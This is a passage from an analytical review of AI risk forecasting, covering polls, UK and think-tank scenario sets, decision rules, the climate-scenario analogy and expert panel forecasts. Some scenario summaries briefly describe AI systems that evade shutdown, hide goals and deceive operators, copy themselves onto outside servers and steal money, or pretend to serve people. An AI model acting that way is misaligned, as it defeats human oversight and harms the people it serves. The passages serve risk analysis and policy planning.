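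Another version of the charge is regulatory capture, meaning that the companies want rules that shut out their competitors. The evidence is mixed. Anthropic supported safety laws in California and New York that exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, which doesn't fit a plan to shut out start-ups. But a shared limit on the pace of development would probably help whichever company is ahead when it begins. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race, and Amodei himself presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage. Karpf concludes that the industry shouldn't set its own pace. That seems right even if the forecast is entirely true, because the companies would still have a commercial interest in the rules.

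### Extinction and present harms

Lennard (2026) sets aside what the executives believe and argues, in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, that talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid dealing with existing harms. She notes that it came just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. She also objects to presenting the future as a choice between apocalypse and salvation, because this leaves out a future in which AI makes a few people very rich and many lives somewhat worse.

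The charge that talk of AI catastrophe distracts from present harms is partly a claim about what people worry about, and there is good evidence on that part. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Participants were much more concerned about the immediate harms than about extinction to begin with.

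So extinction talk doesn't seem to crowd out other worries, at least for individual readers over a short period. But reading a few headlines in a survey is much less exposure than living through a week in which extinction dominated the news. The experiments also can't show whether newspapers printed fewer stories about data centres or legislators spent less time on them, and Lennard's argument is at least as much about this kind of attention. Someone could check this by counting news stories and committee hearings before and after September 2026.

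Amodei's writing partly supports the charge. His January essay discusses job losses and concentrated wealth at length, and neither is distant science fiction. But he also says that data centres' water use isn't a real problem. Critics who consider data centres a serious harm will reasonably hear this as a company leader telling the public what to be afraid of.

### Why build it at all?

Coxon anticipated the most common response to his posts, which was to ask why these people are still building AI if they truly believe it could kill everyone. That is a criticism of their conduct, and a probability alone cannot answer it. The answer depends on how the risk would change if the company stopped.

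Suppose the chance of disaster is 25% with Anthropic in the race. Staying makes the world safer if Anthropic's departure would raise the risk to 27%, because the remaining companies would be less careful. Staying makes the world more dangerous if its departure would lower the risk to 22%, because the others would feel less pressure to hurry. The forecast is 25% in both cases, so a critic and a defender of Anthropic could agree on it. paddo makes a similar point about Amodei and Coxon, arguing that when a chief executive agrees with the person who resigned in protest, their disagreement was never about the facts.

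Amodei mainly argues that others would build the technology anyway, some of them in authoritarian states, and that a careful company can get the rest of the industry to improve its safety practices. He calls this a "race to the top". For example, he asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice persuaded them, and says those companies usually become more interested in the practice after a few such messages. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. The dispute is mainly about whether the safety improvements outweigh the speedup, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure that.

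He also thinks that delaying AI means more people die. His father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to about 95% within three or four years, according to Fortune (2025). For someone who thinks AI could bring either abundance or disaster, refusing to build it is therefore not obviously safe, as it would be if the product were dangerous and had no great benefits. But this is a reason for somebody to build AI, not for Anthropic in particular to do so.

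A reporter explained in an interview on TPT, a public television station, that Coxon thought no private company could do this safely while facing competitors at home and a race with China, so governments had to step in. Amodei partly accepts this view in his proposals for legislation.

Critics also object that nobody outside the AI companies has agreed to a 25% or a 10% risk, whereas airline passengers can refuse to board. No estimate of the risk would settle this objection. The economic models of how much extinction risk to accept are about what a whole society should choose, but here a few companies are choosing for everyone and earning money from it. Amodei writes that society must have a say, and that slowing down would allow time for it.

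The fairest test of the leaders' sincerity is probably what their companies give up. Lotz (2026) reported in November, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, that Anthropic had delayed training. The company has also let in outside evaluators, and its founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. But it was also preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion.

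Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. This promise would mean more if he named the evidence that would change his mind, particularly since Anthropic's own head of alignment science says there is no plan yet for superintelligence. The two statements are compatible, because safe AI could be possible even if nobody yet knows how to build it, but together they are not very reassuring. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei opens with AI's great potential and asserts that things will turn out well if everyone does their job, without really arguing for it. Amodei's defence of building AI depends on that assertion, so it is the claim that most needs an argument.

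### What the public makes of it

Public First polled 2,064 American adults for POLITICO from 13 to 15 September about whether AI leaders who issue warnings are sincere. About half said the leaders believe what they say, and the rest either doubted it or weren't sure. The view that the warnings are marketing was therefore far from universal, even in the week when it was most in the news.

Several polls have asked specifically about extinction, in questions that sound alike but differ. SmarterArticles describes two, and Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, describes the one by Blue Rose Research. The questions are paraphrased here.

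| Pollster and date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Yahoo News, October 2025 | How likely is it that AI will destroy humanity? | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Blue Rose Research, September 2026 | How likely is it that advanced AI will eventually threaten humanity's survival? | 64% somewhat or very likely |
| Public First for POLITICO, September 2026 | How great is the risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity? | 63% at least a moderate risk |

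The ten-point difference between YouGov's 53% and the POLITICO poll's 63% does not show that fear rose in a year. A person who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction could call that a moderate risk and also call extinction unlikely. The POLITICO total includes 17% who called destruction almost certain, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. Without the last group, the total is 37%, well below YouGov's figure.

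The Blue Rose results are better evidence of a shift because the firm tracks opinion over time. The Bloomberg journalist Joe Weisenthal said its chart showed a year's worth of change in a week. Critics have accused the firm of asking leading questions about AI. Leading questions would cast serious doubt on the 64% figure but less on the change, provided that the questions stayed the same.

The public also seems able to be hopeful and worried at once. In the YouGov survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, although finding a chatbot useful today is not the same as being hopeful about the future. The Pew Research Center regularly asks a more informative question, which is whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In 2025, 38% chose "equally". By mid-2026, 52% were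 more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021, but people who gave that answer may still be somewhat excited.

None of these polls asked people for the probabilities of both a very good and a very bad outcome, so they can't show how many people consider both plausible. Neither the polls nor Hoes and Gilardi asked whether a speaker who predicts both sounds inconsistent. The evidence that audiences hear a contradiction comes mostly from the impressions of journalists such as VandeHei and Allen, who write that critics see either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing when companies warn about AI while spending hundreds of billions to build it.

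Researchers could test directly, and fairly cheaply, whether reactions to a split forecast depend on who gives it. They could show people the same forecast from either a company leader or a university professor, then ask whether the speaker had contradicted themselves and whether they trusted the speaker. If people found the professor consistent and the company leader inconsistent, the problem would lie with the messenger, and a better chart or clearer percentages would do little to fix it.

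## Government scenarios published without probabilities

Company leaders have estimated the probability of an AI disaster, but civil servants who describe good and bad futures for AI usually give no probabilities. The fullest British example is the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of five scenarios for how AI could develop by 2030. The Office wrote a first set in 2023 and published it in April 2025. It replaced that set in June 2026, after working with the AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models) and with experts from universities and companies. *AI Scenarios 2030* describes estimating the likelihood of each scenario as "outside the scope".

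### How six uncertainties became five stories

The Office starts with what it calls critical uncertainties, factors that matter a great deal to the future of AI and are hard to predict. There are six:

- capability, or how fast AI improves and at which tasks it beats people
- distribution, or how many companies and countries have leading AI and how easily others can get it
- security, or whether AI stays under control and how badly criminals and hostile states can misuse it
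- adoption, or how widely people use AI and how much they let it do alone
- labour displacement, or whether AI mostly replaces workers or mostly helps them
- global cooperation, or whether countries agree on rules or race each other

Each has a scale from 1 to 5, and the ends of the scale are the most extreme outcomes the Office considers plausible for 2030. A capability score of 1 therefore still means AI much better than the AI of 2026.

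The method dates from 2023, when there were five uncertainties. Two extremes for each gave 32 combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other, threw out combinations that didn't make sense together, and had 13 left. Experts then voted for the five that were most diverse and informative. In 2026 the Office split labour displacement off from adoption and rewrote all the stories. These are the scores:

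| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The experts voted for variety, so the set can't show how likely slow progress or anything else is.

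The scores are also easy to misread because a 5 is good for security but bad for jobs. The Office draws each scenario as a shape on a six-pointed chart. In its written description of the Slow Burn chart, it calls the scenario weak in displacement, which makes losing few jobs sound like a failure.

### Good and bad in the same story

In Slow Burn, shortages of computing power and good training data slow AI progress after 2028. Few people lose their jobs and cyber defences mostly hold, but a fall in the AI market slows economic growth and many young people come to rely on AI companions for friendship. In Open Frontier, AI is equally limited, but the best freely downloadable models are nearly as good as the private ones. Businesses and smaller countries benefit because they no longer depend on a few American companies. Criminals benefit too, and operators occasionally lose control of AI systems,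 which gather resources and evade shutdown.

Augmented Growth is the most hopeful scenario. AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but people stay involved, real wages rise and public services improve. Even there, many workers can't do their jobs when the AI fails, and countries suspect each other of cheating on safety standards. Transformation Economy has the same capability score and similar medical advances, but firms mainly use AI to replace staff. Only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones, and most of the profits go abroad.

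Of the scenarios, Take-Off has both the greatest scientific progress and the most serious danger. From 2029, AI outperforms experts at virtually every cognitive task, and decades' worth of scientific discoveries are made within years. The economy grows as fast as it did in the post-war boom. But the leading AI has acquired hidden goals during training, deceives its operators and controls critical systems.

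Take-Off shows better than the Dallas Fed chart that AI could be both wonderful and terrible. The chart has separate lines for abundance and extinction, whereas in Take-Off the good and bad outcomes both come from very capable AI, so a reader is less likely to think that hope and fear contradict each other. The disadvantage is that none of the five stories reaches either extreme by 2030. The Office warns in its key findings that AI could do "potentially even existential" harm if governments don't intervene, but in the stories that threat appears only as the most extreme possibility in Take-Off's outlook to 2040.

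### Hints about likelihood

The Office still hints at what it expects. It writes in its key findings that AI capabilities "will continue to increase" and that the market for the most advanced AI will probably stay concentrated. In its comparison with the 2023 set, it explains that it replaced a scenario called AI Disappoints with Slow Burn because it considers AI unlikely to disappoint conclusively. It also sorts the scenarios by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off, and many readers will take "continued" as the central forecast.

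That label may be too cautious. According to the Office, the length of software task that leading AI can complete about half the time rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is about 7.5 doublings in 23 months, or one every three months. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take fewer than four more doublings. AI would get there in early 2027 at the recent pace, or in spring 2028 at the older rate of one doubling every seven months. The two "continued" scenarios describe that ability in 2029 or 2030.

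The Office anticipates this objection and reasonably responds that it didn't extrapolate from any single benchmark, and that the measure covers tidy software tasks, not messier kinds of work. But without probabilities, readers can't tell whether its experts consider the middle scenarios the most likely.

### What officials do with the stories

The Office recommends three exercises. In *backcasting*, officials choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In *stress testing*, they run a policy through all five scenarios and note where it fails, who loses and what they could change now. In the third, they add a shock, such as safety checks that fail because nobody can test a general-purpose system on everything it might do. They should also ask whether a proposal makes any of the scenarios more likely.

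The scenarios leave out any action by the UK government so that officials can add their own policies and compare the results. Each scenario is therefore a kind of conditional forecast of what could happen if the government does nothing new.

The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the set by dropping the two slow scenarios and extending Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off further into the future. Its officials treated highly capable AI as a given, because they thought the important question was how the health system would use and govern it. They then examined the effects on patients, staff, care services and equality, and interviewed clinicians, regulators and AI experts to check whether the scenarios were credible.

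Dropping the slow scenarios saves work, and a health service probably needs more preparation for powerful AI than for weak AI. But for planning purposes, dropping them is the same as giving slow progress a probability of zero. The department had to decide how much weight to give each scenario without any probabilities from the Office.

### Ten endings from a think tank

*The future of AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, takes a similar approach on a larger scale, with five scenarios that each have two endings.

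| Scenario | One ending | The other ending |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI is modest, cheap and useful | Hackers strip the safeguards from open models and cybercrime surges |
| Big AI | AI agents raise growth, and Europe has its own supplier | A few American firms become too powerful for governments to resist |
| Diplomacy | A treaty makes AI safe and very productive, but a few licensed firms dominate | Trust breaks down and the great powers resume the race |
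| Arms race | An uneasy truce between three blocs | War over Taiwan |
| Take-off | Self-improving AI ends scarcity | AI that only pretended to serve people pursues its own goals |

Each scenario's endings share a history until they split. In Diplomacy, an AI agent copies itself onto outside servers and steals about $140,000 before anyone stops it, which frightens governments into cooperating. Take-off comes closest to a split forecast because the same events lead to either abundance or loss of control. With ten endings, readers are less likely to mistake one for the prediction, as many did with AI 2027, but few officials will have time to read all ten.

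The endings are most useful when someone's decision determines which one happens. In Arms race, China either lands troops on Taiwan or blockades it, and diplomats might influence that choice. In Plateau, the good ending happens if one enormous training run disappoints and the bad one if it succeeds, and a government can do little about that.

To build the set, the Centre for Future Generations cut 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can at least triple the speed of AI research. These have 512 possible combinations of answers. The Centre excluded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. The four exclusions it describes would leave 210 on their own. It grouped the remaining combinations into about ten stories and revised them with the help of 20 experts, none directly affiliated with industry.

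Among other futures, the Centre left out those in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse. It did so because misuse matters more for policy, and it says it does not consider those futures unlikely. A reader who counted the endings as equally likely would therefore overestimate the danger of open models.

The Centre considered giving likelihoods but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to think about each possibility and the decisions that lead there. Yet one of its main conclusions is that non-disruptive scenarios are unlikely, which is a claim about probability. It also gives yearly numbers for some trends, including scores on a test of how well AI does research tasks, where a score of 1 matches a strong human-made solution. Take-off, its most dramatic scenario, has a score of 1.21 for the end of 2025, the same as the median prediction on the forecasting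 site Metaculus. This match doesn't make the scenario's later years likely, but it would have been worth pointing out to readers who thought Take-off was a remote possibility.

### Planning before anyone agrees on the odds

The Government Office for Science says that AI involves deep uncertainty, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown. (Planners also use the term when experts can't agree on the probabilities.) The Office also says that more data or calculation can't resolve this uncertainty. That goes too far, since new data about AI's abilities was one of the Office's reasons for rewriting the scenarios.

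The research organisation RAND makes a better case in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Military planners disagree about how likely a war over Taiwan is, but they prepare for one anyway. They pick cases that are plausible, would have serious consequences, and need preparation that nobody has done. RAND wants governments to plan for AI the same way, and warns against building plans around the future that feels most comfortable.

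Officials can start work using scenarios without probabilities, but they can't use them to decide how much to spend. RAND admits that a mention of catastrophe could justify almost any amount of precaution, while badly designed rules do harm that is hard to see, such as preventing research. It recommends starting with measures that help in every scenario, such as hiring technical staff in government and building the ability to test AI systems. To decide what else to fund, a minister with a limited budget still has to judge whether the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 20%.

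RAND also recommends tying plans to observable events. If AI can by itself complete software projects that take several weeks, or automates more than half of AI research, governments should review any plan that assumes slow progress. The evidence used to trigger a policy should suit that policy. Governments should act on security when AI demonstrates a dangerous ability, even if nobody is selling it yet. Help for workers can wait until there are signs of job losses, but governments must set up the programmes beforehand because passing laws and building new administration take years.

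Elsewhere the review warns against using such events to trigger automatic responses. AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and policy didn't change much after any of them. People dispute what a milestone means once AI reaches it. The two pieces of advice are compatible if a trigger requires officials to reassess policy by a certain date but leaves the response open.

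RAND's third recommendation, which matters most for forecasters, is to make conditional forecasts, such as how the expected path of AI would change with different levels of investment or a new diplomatic agreement. A minister who knows only that something has a 20% chance of happening can't tell whether any available action would change that chance.

Language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) drafted most of the review's text. RAND's researchers chose the direction, checked the references and rewrote sections. They report that early drafts contained invented citations and misattributed quotations. This is a reason to treat the review as a summary of what others have written, though it matters less for the three recommendations, which readers can judge for themselves.

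### Three policies in three futures

An example with invented numbers shows what officials can and can't decide without probabilities. In the example, a government can speed up AI with few rules, hedge by adopting AI more slowly while paying for safety testing and help for workers, or restrict the most capable systems. It considers a good, a middling and a catastrophic scenario.

*Regret* is the difference between a policy's result and the best result any of the policies achieves in the same scenario. The table gives it in brackets after each result.

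| Policy | Good | Middling | Catastrophic | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up | 100 (0) | 30 (0) | −100 (90) | 90 |
| Hedge | 70 (30) | 25 (5) | −40 (30) | 30 |
| Restrict | 20 (80) | 10 (20) | −10 (0) | 80 |

A common rule is to choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret, which here is hedging. Hedging is robust because its result is never far from the best one. Applying this rule does not require estimating probabilities.

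With probabilities, the government can compare expected values instead. Here are the results for an optimistic and a pessimistic set:

| Policy | 60% good, 30% middling, 10% catastrophic | 30% good, 30% middling, 40% catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up | 59 | −1 |
| Hedge | 45.5 | 12.5 |
| Restrict | 14 | 5 |

Speeding up is best for the optimist and hedging is best for the pessimist. If the probability of the middling scenario stays at 30%, speeding up is best when the chance of catastrophe is below 25%, hedging is best from there to about 49%, and restricting is best above that. The government therefore doesn't need a precise probability. For example, experts may disagree over whether the chance of catastrophe is 5% or 15%, but speeding up is best in either case.

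A serious weakness of the regret rule is that a very unlikely scenario can determine its choice. If the catastrophe is five times as bad under every policy (−500, −200 and −50), the rule now picks restriction, even if everyone agrees that the chance of catastrophe is one in a million. On expected value, restriction wins only if that chance is above about 20%, and speeding up is still best below about 7%. Whoever writes the worst scenario therefore has a great deal of influence over the decision, and officials who use this rule should at least ask whether that scenario is likely enough to justify that influence.

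So far the example has assumed that the policy doesn't affect which scenario happens. With the original values and chances of 50% good, 30% middling and 20% catastrophic, speeding up is worth 39 and hedging 34.5. But if hedging also moves five percentage points from the catastrophic scenario to the good one, its value rises to 40 and it becomes the better choice. This is why RAND wants forecasts tied to actions, and why the Office is right to ask whether a proposal makes a scenario more likely. But an official who answers only "yes" or "no" may still not know whether the change is large enough to justify the proposal.

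### Climate scientists had this argument first

In 2000 the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions for the 21st century in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, and declined to say which were more likely. As its terms of reference required, the report also left out any future policy aimed at climate change, much as the British AI scenarios leave out new action by the UK government.

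The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that the world must assess how likely global warming is before it can combat it. Two months later, Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who helped create the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not guess which is most likely.

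Both positions have merit. An engineer building a sea wall has to choose one height and can't build for every scenario, so it helps to know how likely each one is. But future emissions depend on what governments decide, so a probability of high emissions is partly a prediction of whether people will heed the warning. Amodei's objection to treating AI as a roll of the dice is similar. This supports making forecasts conditional on what people decide, but it doesn't rule out probabilities altogether.

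People assigned probabilities to the scenarios anyway. In July 2001, the same month as Grübler and Nakićenović's reply, other climate scientists who needed a range for future warming treated 35 of the scenarios as equally likely. Ho, Budescu and Bosetti (2019), in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*, later asked experts for their own probabilities and found that the experts did not consider all the scenarios equally likely.

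The worst confusion was over RCP8.5, the highest of four scenarios that climate modellers began using around 2011. According to Eos' *Why the IPCC Seems Poised to Eliminate Its Most Extreme Emissions Scenario*, its developers meant it as a very high baseline, with nearly 5°C of warming by 2100, and never as a forecast. But many people called it "business as usual". That phrase can mean what happens without climate policy, which is a condition, or what will happen if things go on as they are, which sounds like a prediction. Even senior scientists made this mistake. *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead* (Pielke, 2026) quotes two who in 2021 defended the label as "100% accurate".

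In April 2026 the researchers who design scenarios for the next round of climate models dropped emissions as high as those in RCP8.5, calling them implausible given cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emission trends. In May President Trump wrote that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!", which treats a scenario as a failed prediction. More serious critics say that RCP8.5 was never very plausible, so dropping it is no evidence of progress on emissions. Skeptical Science's *On the death of RCP8.5* replies that the scenario could have been unlikely from the start and still have become less likely because of such progress. A rough probability published in 2011 would make it easier to see how much of the change came from events and how much from correcting an old misunderstanding.

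The debate remains unsettled in 2026. Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* describes the new set as a handful of scenarios spanning a wide range of plausible outcomes, which is close to what Grübler and Nakićenović wanted. But the modellers have tied their medium scenarios to current policy and removed a scenario because it had become too unlikely, so they now make some of the judgements Schneider asked for.

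The new ceiling doesn't settle what planners should prepare for, either. *Scenarios for CMIP7*, a statement from the scenario modellers' consortium IAMC, notes that warming could exceed 4°C by 2100 even with lower emissions, because scientists don't know exactly how strongly the climate will respond. *New Global Climate Scenarios* (2026), from the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, advises planners in the Netherlands to keep using their existing range, since both ends are still possible.

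Take-Off could easily be misread in the way the climate scenario RCP8.5 was. It describes a world in which Britain does nothing new, so campaigners could present it as the future Britain is heading for, and opponents could call it a failed prediction if 2030 arrives without it. The Government Office for Science says clearly that its scenarios aren't predictions, but a similar statement from the IPCC didn't prevent the misreading of RCP8.5. Some forecasters have put probabilities on scenarios like these. A smaller step would be to state at the top of each story what it assumes about policy and whether the experts consider it a central case or an outer limit.

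## Scenarios with probabilities attached

The British government's scenarios left officials to guess how likely each one was. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, asks a panel for numerical forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the monthly surveys the Institute has sent since June 2025 to 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions.

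### Three speeds of progress

The first survey introduced three stories about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | AI handles about half of those that take an expert eight hours | AI handles almost all of those that take up to five days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
| Science | AI writes good literature reviews, but people make nearly all the breakthroughs | Automated labs with human assistants make fast but incremental advances | AI does years of research in days, weeks or months and designs cancer cures for individual patients |
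| Novels | Need heavy rewriting by people | Good enough for a mainstream publisher, with normal editing | Good enough for a Pulitzer prize |
| Household robots | Make coffee in some modern homes, slowly and with some help | Do the same in any American home as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing too |

The stories cover AI capability but not adoption. An AI that can do a bookkeeper's job counts even if the law forbids companies to use it. But it has to do the job about as reliably as a professional did in 2025, and cost no more than the professional's salary.

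The most recent weights in print come from the February 2026 survey. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, list the medians:

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts (231) | 24% | 50% | 20% | 94% |
| Superforecasters (55) | 26% | 54% | 15% | 95% |
| Public (706) | 28% | 49% | 20% | 97% |

The rows don't add up to 100% because these are medians, as in the AI Impacts survey. The experts' median for rapid progress was 20% both here and in the Institute's first survey. But the Institute published averages for the first survey, and the experts' average was 23%, so comparing the published figures would wrongly suggest that the experts had become slightly more cautious.

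### What the percentages measure

In December 2030, the Institute will ask its panel which scenario best matches what has happened. It now asks panellists to predict what percentage of the panel will pick each scenario, rather than to estimate how likely each scenario is.

This gives a vague story a definite answer, but it changes the meaning of the number. Suppose one panellist is certain that progress will be uneven and that 30% of the panel will call it rapid. Another thinks there is a 30% chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid, and a 70% chance that nobody will. Both should enter 30%, although only the second is uncertain about what will happen. Murphy and colleagues report the average as a "chance" that the world most closely mirrors the scenario, which describes the second panellist's forecast better than the first's.

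Together, the three stories also have to cover every possible future. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a critic complains that even the slow story describes something close to AGI. That is an exaggeration, since in the slow story people still make the scientific breakthroughs and robots need help with the dishwasher. But the critic is right that AI improves substantially in all three stories. The OECD did include a scenario called "progress stalls" among the four it wrote for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Panellists who expect a stall have to choose slow progress, and those who expect superintelligence in 2029 have to choose rapid progress. The experts' 20% for rapid progress therefore covers both very good AI workers and AI far beyond any human, a difference that matters to someone worried about extinction.

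The scenarios also overlap, because AI could progress rapidly in one area and slowly in another. One panellist expected rapid progress in most areas but only moderate progress in robotics. The Institute tells panellists to choose whichever scenario fits best overall, so two people who agree on every fact in 2030 could still choose differently if one gives more weight to AI's ability to write novels and the other to its ability to do housework.

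Precise definitions help, but people can still misunderstand a scenario. In a pilot survey with the Institute, METR (2025) asked about AI progress suddenly becoming three times as fast, defined in terms of "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. Some participants' written explanations suggested that they had understood the speed-up differently.

The choice of experts also matters a lot. Karger and colleagues gave the same three stories to a separate sample of economists and AI specialists between October 2025 and February 2026. That sample's median probability for rapid progress was 10%, half the panel's figure. Some of the gap may come from timing, and some from the second sample being more than half economists. But the panel's economists also gave 20%, while those in the second sample gave 10%. A policymaker should probably read either number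 as somewhere between 10% and 20%.

### Good and bad results at the same speed

The speed of AI progress is a poor guide to whether its results will be good. Rapid progress could bring both a cure for cancer and a catastrophe, so a 20% chance of rapid progress doesn't mean a 20% chance of either one. The panel therefore asks separate conditional questions about what would follow from each speed.

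The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about the dangers of AI in May and June 2026 and about its benefits in June and July. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of all people die within five years. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the forecasts of benefits.

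| Median expert's forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

So the same panel expects much more danger and much better health from the same kind of progress. This is one of the clearest published forecasts in which AI makes the future both better and more dangerous, but it is spread over two reports. Someone who read only one would see either a fivefold rise in the risk of mass death or ten more years of life. The Institute announced in the first report that the second would follow as a counterpoint, but a table like the one above would have been more useful in both.

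A reader can combine these forecasts to make a rough comparison. With 8 billion people alive, a catastrophe would kill at least 800 million, so eight extra percentage points of risk amount to at least 64 million expected deaths. At the 2050 rate of 1.15 million lives saved a year from the three diseases, it would take about 55 years to save that many people. Counting longer lives for everyone else could easily reverse the result. The medians also come from different questions and may not match any one person's views, so the comparison illustrates how large the stakes are on each side and is not an argument against rapid progress.

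The figure of 95 years barely reflects the danger. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance that life expectancy will have collapsed by 2100, the overall median is roughly the 44th percentile of the other 90% of futures, only a little lower than it would be without the risk. A median forecast of life expectancy can therefore look optimistic even when the forecaster is seriously worried about catastrophe.

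Some of the panel's other answers fit neither the utopian nor the catastrophic picture very well. The median expert gives about a 25% chance that, with rapid progress, two of the eight largest democracies become authoritarian by 2040. People's average rating of their own lives, which was 5.44 out of 10 worldwide in 2025, barely changes in any scenario.

Knowing how fast AI will improve would leave most of the uncertainty about the economy unresolved. Karger and colleagues split the variance in their experts' forecasts into a part that comes from not knowing whether progress will be rapid and a part that would remain if that were known. For GDP growth in 2050, the first part is only about 5% of the total. Some of the rest is disagreement between experts about how very capable AI would affect the economy, but most of it is each expert's own uncertainty. A plan that treats "the rapid scenario"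 as a single future therefore ignores most of the uncertainty.

The panel also forecasts how much AI will matter by 2040, on a scale that the writer Nate Silver devised to compare technologies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in the spring 2026 survey, experts gave AI a 35% chance of mattering as much as electricity, 24% as much as agriculture, and 11% as much as the rise of humans. The scale measures only the size of AI's impact, so the top level could be utopia or extinction. When asked separately whether AI would be good for the United States over the next 20 years, 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public said yes. These two questions don't give a probability for the most important combination, an impact that is both enormous and bad.

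### Questions that show which future is approaching

A probability for 2030 can't be checked until 2030. In their 2020 Foreign Affairs article, *A Better Crystal Ball*, J. Peter Scoblic, a writer on foreign policy and strategy, and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments first identified superforecasters, proposed a way to learn something sooner. They observe that scenario planners describe large futures that nobody can score, while forecasters score well on narrow questions that may not matter much. They suggest writing several scenarios and deriving a cluster of short-term questions from each. Together, the answers can shift the odds of each scenario, though no single answer settles which future is coming.

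Tetlock is also one of the researchers behind the panel, and its three speeds of progress can serve as an example. Suppose a forecaster starts with 25% on slow progress, 55% on moderate and 20% on rapid, and writes three questions about the end of 2027. The forecaster then has to estimate a probability for each question in every scenario. The questions and numbers are invented.

| Question | If slow | If moderate | If rapid |
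|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI finish four in five software projects that take an expert a month? | 10% | 30% | 80% |
| Can a robot on sale load a dishwasher unaided in a home that is new to it? | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Has an automated lab found a battery material that a manufacturer uses? | 10% | 30% | 60% |

Bayes' rule gives the new odds between two scenarios. The forecaster multiplies the old odds by the probability of the answer in one scenario divided by its probability in the other. The odds of rapid against moderate progress start at 20 to 55, or 0.36. If the answer to the software question is yes, they become 0.36 × 80/30 = 0.97, so the two scenarios are now about equally likely. If the answer to the robot question is no, the forecaster uses the chances of a no, which are 50% and 80%, and the odds fall to 0.97 × 50/80 = 0.61. A yes on the battery question doubles them to 1.21. The same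 steps for all three scenarios give:

| After this answer | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any answers | 25% | 55% | 20% |
| Software: yes | 7% | 47% | 46% |
| Robot: no | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| Battery: yes | 3% | 44% | 53% |

Rapid progress has gone from the least likely scenario to the most likely, although one of the three answers counted against it.

The forecaster can update the weights before the end of 2027. The starting numbers imply a 35% chance that the answer to the software question will be yes (0.25 × 10% + 0.55 × 30% + 0.20 × 80%). If good forecasters raise their estimate to 60% next month, and nothing else changes, the weight on rapid progress should rise from 20% to about 30%. If they already say 60% today, either the weights or the numbers in the first table are wrong.

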